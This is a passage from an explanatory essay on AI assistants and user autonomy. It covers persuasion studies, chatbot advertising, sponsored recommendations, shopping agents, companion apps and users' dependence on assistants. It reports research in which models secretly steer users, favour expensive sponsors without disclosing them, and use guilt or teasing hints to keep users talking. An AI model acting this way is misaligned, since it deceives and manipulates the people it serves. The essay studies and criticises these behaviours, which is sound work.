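| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

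The paper's abstract gives the first two purchase figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, which would make the gap smaller but still large. Most people who used the assistant that had a hidden aim considered it helpful, and few mentioned suspecting an ulterior motive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) likewise found that most people did not notice a chatbot steering them towards sponsored books.

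The results probably exaggerate what would happen in a shop, because participants had no money at stake, the products had no brand names and the assistant was almost their only source of advice. The comparison also combines two effects, since people who used the manipulative assistant received bad advice and also lost the help that guided many users of the helpful one towards the good option.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a secret goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. Others talked to a model that had the same goal but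 was not instructed to use these tactics and was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second model's. Yet the two models had similar effects on people's views and willingness to sign a petition, and both had larger effects than the cards. The tactics made more difference on other topics, where they helped to strengthen people's existing preferences about investments and reverse their preferences about supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because people recognised them as pressure.

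Since both models had a secret goal, the experiments cannot separate the goal's effect from that of ordinary one-sided argument. Even so, Akbulut et al. and Sabour et al. both found that manipulative tactics often add little to the influence of an assistant that already has a hidden goal. This fits Klenk's account, in which manipulation depends on why an influencer uses a method rather than on which method they use. Checking an assistant only for tactics such as guilt trips and false deadlines would miss much of its influence.

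### Paid participants and everyday users

Participants in these studies were paid to take part, whereas a campaign cannot make Ruth discuss road charges for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people to have such conversations may be the most important limit on political persuasion by AI. Their own participants could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have held some interest. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

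One conversation also competes with many other influences. Ruth will hear about the road charge from colleagues, newspapers and perhaps the other side's chatbot, and the effects of two equally persuasive campaigns might largely cancel out. The experiments did not capture this because they measured opinions before anyone could argue the other side.

Not all of this influence is bad for autonomy. Someone who gives up a false belief because of good evidence has used her judgement well, and she may be better able to pursue her goals. Klenk would still ask whether the AI gave her the evidence because it was good or only because it would persuade her. One test is to tell the same model to argue for something false. Most of the models in the conspiracy experiments did so readily, which suggests that whether they gave good evidence depended on who was instructing them.

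The objection about paid participants is weaker for everyday assistants, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Ruth might ask her assistant about the road charge because she wants to know, and believe the answer because its advice on other subjects has been good. Trust seems to matter. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, conspiracy belief fell about two points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, though people with little trust also changed their minds.

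Repetition might also offset the fading. Suppose that each conversation moves Ruth 10 points, that 40% of any effect remains a month later, and that she has one such conversation a month. Her opinion would eventually settle into a cycle in which it was about 17 points from where she started after each conversation and 7 points just before the next:

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7

16.7 × 0.4 ≈ 6.7

This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely once Ruth has heard the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

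Across the experiments in which a chatbot argued for or against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have learned from experience to doubt what a chatbot tells them, or they may have differed from other people before they began using one.

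## Whose interests an assistant serves: advertising, personal data and delegated purchases

The chatbots in those experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to. In everyday use, companies give the instructions, and they have large computing bills. An assistant's recommendations may therefore depend on how its maker earns money.

### How assistants earn money

Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that she keeps waking up with a sore back. It could suggest some stretches, a $400 mattress or a $900 one. The table shows what each of four sources of income would reward (the 10% commission is illustrative).

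| Source of income | What the company earns | What this rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The same monthly fee whatever Ruth does | Keeping her satisfied enough to renew |
| Business contract | A fee from an organisation that uses the model | Usefulness to that organisation |
| Advertising | A payment if she sees or clicks on an ad | Frequent use, and conversations about things to buy |
| Commission | Nothing for the stretches, $40 or $90 for a mattress | Purchases, especially expensive ones |

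A company that earns its money from subscriptions has little reason to sell Ruth a mattress. It also has less reason to prolong her conversations, because heavy users cost more to serve. But she may renew her subscription because the assistant flatters her. The conflict of interest can also return when a shop pays to use the model, because the shop can instruct it to sell the shop's products.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers. OpenAI defends advertising mainly by arguing that it pays for access for users who don't subscribe.

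### Advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan, may see a labelled ad below a reply. Software chooses the ad using the subject and intent of the conversation, advertisers' bids and, if personalisation is on, past chats and saved memories. If personalisation is off, the software still uses the current chat but no others. Free users can remove ads if they accept fewer messages and tools.

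OpenAI also says that ads do not influence answers, that they run on separate systems, and that the chat model cannot see an ad unless the user shares it. According to the company, advertisers get total views and clicks but no conversations. It says it keeps ads away from discussions of health and politics, and that it does not optimise for time spent.

Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended these ads to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, and promised to label them clearly. According to *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* (The Keyword), Google told advertisers that it would target ads using the whole conversation, including the generated answer. In December, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported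 that Google also planned to identify commercial intent from conversations in Gemini, its main assistant.

One of Google's new formats makes ads and answers harder to tell apart. In May 2026, Google said it was testing ads in which its Gemini model writes an "independent AI explainer" about the product, next to the advertiser's own material. Google labels the whole ad as sponsored, but the technology that answers Ruth's question would also write part of the ad, and she might trust both equally.

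Meta can profit from a conversation with its AI tools without putting an ad in it. According to *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), the company uses people's interactions with these tools to customise the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

### Testing the promise about answers

Outsiders have few ways to check these commitments. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords*, reports an analysis in which AI Mode rarely cited advertisers as sources. This is consistent with Google keeping ads and answers apart, but an answer can favour a product without citing its maker.

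OpenAI could also keep its promise in every individual reply and still let advertising shape the assistant's answers over time. The company chooses ads to fit the conversation, so the replies affect which ads it can sell. Suppose two versions of the assistant both answer Ruth honestly, but one mentions mattresses more often. That version would create more chances to show mattress ads, so it would do better in an A/B test that counted advertising revenue, even though no advertiser had influenced an answer. Comparing free and paid accounts would not reveal the change if both used the same model.

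There is no evidence that OpenAI selects models this way, and the company says it puts users' trust before revenue. It could make a stronger commitment by excluding advertising revenue from every measure it uses to train or choose models, and by letting an outside auditor confirm this.

Companies also change their plans about advertising. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) noted that OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in putting ads in ChatGPT conversations. It recommended scepticism because Google's search results, Facebook and Instagram had all started without ads. OpenAI began its test of ads 15 months later.

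The financial pressure is likely to grow. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion by December 2026. That is a little over $3 a year for each of its 900 million weekly users, whereas someone who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to earn more from each free user by showing more ads, choosing them better or placing them where people are more likely to respond.

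### Anthropic's reasons for refusing ads

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* announced that Claude would carry no ads or paid product placements. Its main example, which is close to Ruth's case, is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and surroundings, while an ad-supported one would also have a reason to look for a sale.

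Anthropic gives three further reasons. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and some of it is deeply personal. Developers do not fully understand how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour, so adding a commercial goal could have unpredictable results. Even ads kept separate from the answers give a company an incentive to increase how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short.

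Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, and the refusal is good marketing. It reserves the right to reconsider and promises only to explain why. Its reasoning can still be sound, and its prediction that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it fits Google's move into follow-up questions. Whether separate ads will lead OpenAI to pursue longer conversations is harder to judge, because the evidence would be in the company's internal targets.

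### Models with a conflict of interest

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company asks them to favour its sponsors. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which are roughly to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and from American consumer-protection law. From these they derived seven ways in which an assistant might put the company first:

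- recommending an expensive sponsored product over an equivalent cheaper one
- interrupting a purchase from another seller to suggest a sponsor
- describing the sponsor's product in misleadingly favourable terms
- concealing the sponsorship
- concealing a drawback, such as a high price
- recommending a paid service for a task the assistant can do itself
- recommending a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user

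Most of the tests involved booking a flight. The model's standing instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives results for four of them. The concealment figures cover only cases in which the user asked for another airline and the model brought up the sponsored one anyway.

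| Behaviour | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Over 60% | 71% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

A model that does well on one test can do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested the payday lender, but it almost always failed to mention that an airline was a sponsor. GPT-5.1 never added an advertisement for a study service when it solved a maths problem, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 47% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so testing only for lies would not have revealed the problem.

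They also varied the user's wealth and the size of the commission. They defined the cost to the user as the price divided by her wealth, and the company's gain as the commission rate times the price. If the flights cost $650 and $1,200 and the commission is 10%, the company gains $120 from the more expensive flight. The extra $550 is 27.5% of the wealth of a user with $2,000, but less than 0.3% for a user with $200,000. Most models responded to the cost to the user, and less consistently to the commission. They seem mainly to have followed the request to favour sponsors, but less often when the user would lose a lot. Even so, when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

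A company cannot assume that a further instruction will fix this. When told to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated some of the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. Asking for a table is easy, but the user has to think of it, and it would not help someone who asks for advice about debt and does not realise that a lender is a sponsor. Both OpenAI models mentioned payday lenders in all 200 such conversations, though the count relied on keywords and would have included the occasional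 warning.

The reproduction also showed how easily measurement errors can distort such figures. In an early attempt, the model classifying the replies ran out of space before giving a result, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%.

Neither study shows that a commercial assistant has instructions like these. OpenAI says it keeps advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers. The results are more relevant to a travel site or shop that builds its own assistant on one of these models. Newer models may behave differently.

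### Ads woven into answers

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested the design that OpenAI has promised not to use. Their chatbot inferred a user's interests and personality from the conversation, chose a product related to the topic and worked it into the reply. Someone who asked for a diet plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app.

The researchers told 179 Americans that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some got unlabelled ads, and others got the same ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. The chatbot mentioned products about eight times per conversation.

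Of the people who got labelled ads, 49% did not notice any advertising. Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many thought they were ordinary suggestions. People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, perhaps because a named app is more useful than general advice to count calories. When the researchers brought up advertising, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

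Each group had only about 30 people per model (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), and the researchers measured impressions instead of purchases. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, which a company might not do. Still, the result fits what Salvi and colleagues found with sponsored books.

A label may therefore not prevent manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, because the influence stays hidden from anyone who misses the label. People also trusted the chatbot less when its ads were labelled, which gives companies a reason to make labels easy to overlook. ChatGPT's ads appear in separate boxes, which should make them easier to recognise than ads inside sentences.

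Researchers are already working on how to blend ads into chatbot replies. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes work with a co-author at Google Research on when a chatbot should introduce an ad and how to embed it without interrupting the conversation. This work does not show that Google plans to adopt the design, but it would make adoption easier for any company that wanted to do so.

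### The intention economy

Ruth might search for a removal van in the week she moves house, but months earlier she might tell an assistant that she is thinking of leaving the city, what rent she could afford and why she hesitates. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (December 2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that companies will compete for this kind of information. Platforms have sold people's attention, and in the "intention economy" they would sell signals of what people plan to do. According to a university statement, the researchers expect AI tools to "ultimately manipulate and commodify human plans and purposes".

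The forecast is that companies will trade predictions about people's plans in a new market and steer the plans themselves. Part of this has already happened. OpenAI uses the intent of a conversation to choose ads, and its *Ads in ChatGPT: the basics* offers advertisers messages "aligned with what users are trying to accomplish". Google has similar plans for Gemini. OpenAI says it never sells users' data, and the system it has described publicly sells advertisers access to people at a suitable moment. That protects Ruth's privacy better than selling her conversations would, but a letting agent could still profit from her plan without learning her name.

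Search engines have long sold ads based on what people intend to do, so the change is partly one of degree. Early signs of an intention are also less reliable. Suppose that half of the people who search for a removal van soon move, but only one in twenty of those who mention moving to an assistant do. A removal firm would then have to reach a hundred people who mention moving to find as many customers as it would among ten who search.

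An early signal is worth more if the firm can reach people before its rivals do or make them more likely to move. If a persuasive conversation raised the share who move from one in twenty to one in ten, the signal would be worth twice as much. The threat to autonomy comes from this persuasion, because the assistant would be influencing Ruth while she was still deciding what she wanted. The persuasion experiments make such influence plausible, but they do not show that anyone is selling it.

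The design of assistants may also affect how much people reveal. In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) argue that a humanlike manner encourages people to treat their use of a chatbot as a relationship and so to give its maker more personal data. They base this on earlier research, not a new experiment, but they identify a way for a company to gain from warmth even if the assistant never mentions a product.

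### Purchases by an agent

Some assistants can now act as well as advise. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can browse the web and buy things through a user's accounts. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. A sponsor can influence what an agent like this buys for Ruth without affecting her opinions.

Suppose Ruth writes to an assistant, "Buy me a mattress for a sore back, up to $900." The table lists the steps of the purchase and marks those a sponsor could influence without her noticing.

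| Step | What the agent does | How a sponsor could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Decides what suits a sore back | A manufacturer wrote the guide it consults |
| Choosing tools | Connects to a shopping service | The service offers paid listings |
| Searching | Collects twenty mattresses | A shop puts sponsored products first, and the agent drops the label |
| Comparing | Picks one at $850 | The agent's operator has asked it to favour partners |
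| Reporting | Tells Ruth it has found a good match | It omits a commission and a similar mattress at $500 |
| Paying | Places the order | It accepts an extra warranty that the shop has preselected |
| Remembering | Saves the brand for next time | The next search starts from this sponsor's products |

There is evidence for some of these steps. Wu and colleagues tested comparing and reporting, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that supply ads to connected agents. The other rows describe possibilities that have not been documented. Small risks could still add up. If each of the seven steps had an independent 5% chance of tilting the outcome, at least one step would tilt about 30% of purchases (1 − 0.95⁷).

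Anthropic's rule for commerce is that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any dealings with another company. This would exclude unrequested offers, but it would not be enough here, because Ruth initiated the purchase and every sponsor in the table entered later. A subscription without ads might not protect her either, because the assistant's provider could still take commissions from shops.

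An agent that buys the sponsored mattress does not obviously manipulate Ruth, because she did not choose the mattress and so had no choice for the agent to distort. The wrong is closer to that of a broker who takes a secret payment from the seller. The manipulation is clearer if the agent asks her to approve the order and leaves out the $500 alternative, because it has then selected what she sees in order to get her approval. A request for approval would be of little use to her unless it included the main options the agent rejected, their prices and any payment that depended on her answer.

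Delegation can also protect people. An agent that worked only for Ruth could compare dozens of shops, ignore a countdown timer and refuse the warranty, even at midnight, when she was too tired to do any of this herself.

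## Dependence: attachment to chatbots and deference to their advice

An assistant that worked only for Ruth, never lied to her and took no commissions could still leave her less able to run her own life. She could come to depend on it in several ways:

- **Emotional attachment.** She talks to it every evening, feels low when the conversation ends and sees less of her friends.
- **Deference.** She asks it what to do about her flatmate, her job and her savings, and follows its suggestions without working out what she thinks.
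- **Loss of skill.** It has written all her difficult letters for two years, and she now struggles to write one herself.

Users can become dependent on an assistant even if it makes no false statements and has no hidden aim. Attachment makes it painful to leave, so users may keep using the assistant after they have stopped getting much from it. Deference can lead them to decisions they would not endorse, because even good advice assumes something about what matters to them. Losing a skill leaves them with fewer options and makes it harder to notice when the assistant is wrong. A user can also depend on an assistant in only one of these ways, for instance by letting it do all their arithmetic without feeling attached to it.

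### Companions that resist a goodbye

Firms sell companion chatbots mainly for company or emotional support, and many earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the software a chance to respond before they go. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

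The researchers tested six popular companion apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell from a prepared list. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the farewell were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

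The replies used six tactics, and the researchers tested five of them on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot sent either a neutral or a manipulative reply, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

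| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
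| Describes physically stopping the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

The most effective reply was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, which makes it sound larger than it was, because hardly anyone stayed after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

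The hint seems to have kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics made them angry, which led them to send brief replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, which gave the chatbot another chance to prolong the conversation. Some of the polite ones reassured the chatbot as they left.

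Pleading and threats of restraint made people much more inclined to quit, criticise the app to others and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint kept people longest but had no significant effect on any of these. A company that responded to complaints might therefore drop the pleading and threats but keep the hints. According to the HBS AI Institute (2026), curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they perceived a manipulative intent, so recognising the tactic gives some protection.

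The audit does not show that anyone designed these replies. A language model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce a clingy character without instructions, and on some of the apps users create the characters. But the results for Flourish suggest that a company can avoid such replies. Klenk's account applies even if nobody planned the replies, because a teasing hint gives the user no good reason to stay. The hint may even be true, since the chatbot can always produce one more thing to say.

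Users describe similar pressure in longer relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman reports that her companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. These reports show how a chatbot can come between a user and the people who might disagree with it, though not how common this is.

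### Attachment and loneliness

People also become attached to chatbots that use none of these tactics. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found that Reddit users valued chatbots because they were always available, did not judge and spared them from burdening anyone else. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people tended to express dependence after telling a chatbot about a problem and receiving support, which may have been what they wanted.

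Some studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which they attributed the benefit to feeling heard. PsyPost reports on a trial in which 120 very lonely students either used the companion app Replika regularly or did not, and concludes that the app can relieve loneliness.

Other trials have found no benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. 404 Media described a trial with new university students in which texting a randomly chosen person significantly reduced loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. These results could be consistent with the favourable ones if a conversation brings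 relief that soon wears off.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of a chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assignments had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better than using none.

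The clearest evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

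At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, both by 6 points. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used a cold version.

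Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. They saw it in 23% of participants, including some who had used cold versions. They estimated that one more person would develop the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and some regret at that point seems normal.

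This is close to a measured preference shift, which research on recommenders has mostly lacked. The researchers chose how warm each version would be, so the trial does not show that a company's training would produce the same behaviour. But moderate warmth had the largest effect, and they estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level. Training on ratings of single conversations could encourage such warmth, because those ratings reflect its early appeal but not the later decline. The risk extends beyond companion apps, since most participants who had already used AI for company or emotional support had used a general-purpose assistant.

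### Following an assistant's advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or move to another part of the country.

People often follow advice from chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 British adults, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had only talked about their hobbies, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Giving the model personal information added another four points. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice.

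The advice was mostly sound. Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful content, and the researchers intercepted those. But the people who got the advice were no better off in the long run than the control group.

The trial cannot show how much thought people gave to the advice, but *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. If people deferred blindly, the quality of the justification would have made no difference.

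### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more worrying kinds of deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They regard people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The first part concerns independent judgement, and the other two are close to authenticity.

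A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for this potential, from none to severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
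| Beliefs | The assistant supports doubtful beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it who is right or whether she is a good person | She systematically leaves moral judgements to it |
| Actions | The user regularly leaves significant decisions to it | She hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Even so, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the most common kind.

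The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellbeing and about 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Sycophancy was the most common way conversations could distort beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. In the other two categories, the assistant often caused the problem by doing exactly what the user asked. People asked it to judge their partners or write their messages word for word, and they seldom objected to the result. Ruth could get an accurate account of how couples handle money and then let the assistant decide whether her boyfriend is selfish.

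In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that did not reflect them. Signs of this often included regret. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and later felt that the words were not their own.

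Even so, the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies overall. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The method has serious limits. AI models rated the conversations, and even a small error rate matters when severe cases are so rare. If they wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of a rate of 0.076%. In a test, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure would count a "moderate" and a "severe" rating as agreeing. The study also covered only one company's assistant, and several researchers worked for that company.

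The main limitation is that each transcript ends when the conversation does, so the researchers could not tell whether Ruth sent the message, asked a friend about it first or would have sent something similar anyway. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to tell an assistant that they regret taking its advice. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect changes in the model, in who left ratings or in how much people revealed.

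### Skills that go unused

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using an assistant makes people do worse once it is gone. In the first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

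The first experiment exaggerated the effect because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants could pass by getting answers from GPT-5. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, tested ability before the assistant was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems (10% against 7%) was not significant.

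The results differed according to how people said they had used the assistant:

| Group in the second experiment | People | Problems solved without help | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the results do not establish that answers cause harm but hints do not. Those who ignored the assistant did better than those who never had it, which suggests that more able or motivated people were less likely to ask for answers. The groups had performed similarly on the first test, though its problems were easy.

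The experiments also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. People who worked alone got more practice, and those who had copied answers may have been reluctant to start making an effort for no extra pay. Missed practice matters most to people who are still learning, because a student who gets every answer from an assistant may never acquire the skill. An accountant who does the same for an afternoon loses very little.

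Research in schools and universities supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and others in which high-school students who had practised maths with GPT-4 did worse without it. A version designed to guide students partly prevented this. In another 2025 trial, by Barcaui, university students who had used AI for their coursework also did worse later. Liu and colleagues note that most other studies of lost skills and critical thinking are correlational or small. These studies are weak evidence about a nurse or a lawyer who uses an assistant at work for years.

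### When reliance is sound

Everyone relies on other people and on tools. Ruth believes her doctor, looks things up in books and uses a calculator for her taxes. If she insisted on checking everything herself, she would have little time to think about anything important, so handing over routine work can make her more autonomous. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values.

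Assistants are harder to rely on wisely than calculators because they answer almost any question with the same confidence. A user may trust an assistant's opinion about a quarrel with her flatmate because it was right about her taxes, even though it has only her account of the quarrel. To rely on it wisely, she needs some reason to trust it on that kind of question, such as a record of good answers that she has been able to check.

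The kind of question a user hands over also matters. An assistant can work out which of two jobs would leave her with more money after travel costs. Whether the extra money is worth seeing less of her sister depends on what she values, so she should make that judgement herself, even if she asks for help thinking it through. A person who lets an adviser settle such questions can still be autonomous if she has considered the arrangement and would endorse it knowing how the adviser works and who pays for it. Sharma and colleagues allow for this when they say deference is not a problem in itself. They also think the immediate safety of someone in an acute crisis should come before her independence.

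Ruth must also be able to disagree with the assistant and to stop using it. That takes enough skill to notice a bad answer, as when an accountant sees that a total is ten times too large. Ruth can safely forget how to do long division if she can still estimate the result, but she is in a weaker position if she can no longer tell whether a letter says what she means, because then she cannot check the assistant's work.

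Attachment does not fit these conditions as well. People can love a friend without a record of good answers, and they welcome the ways friendship limits their freedom. A better test is what the attachment displaces. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence by what became secondary to the chatbot as well as by how often people used it. A housebound man who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day may be giving up nothing he wants more, while a teenager who does the same instead of seeing her friends may be giving up a great deal, even if she enjoys every conversation.

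Liu and colleagues want developers to build assistants that protect people's long-term abilities, which would sometimes mean holding back an answer. That could help a student, but it would be irritating and paternalistic for someone who needs a letter by noon and doesn't want to become a better writer. An assistant could instead ask users which kind of help they want, or let them decide in advance, as people in the phone experiment did when they set their own time limits.

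## Arguments over whether assistants and platforms raise the same concern

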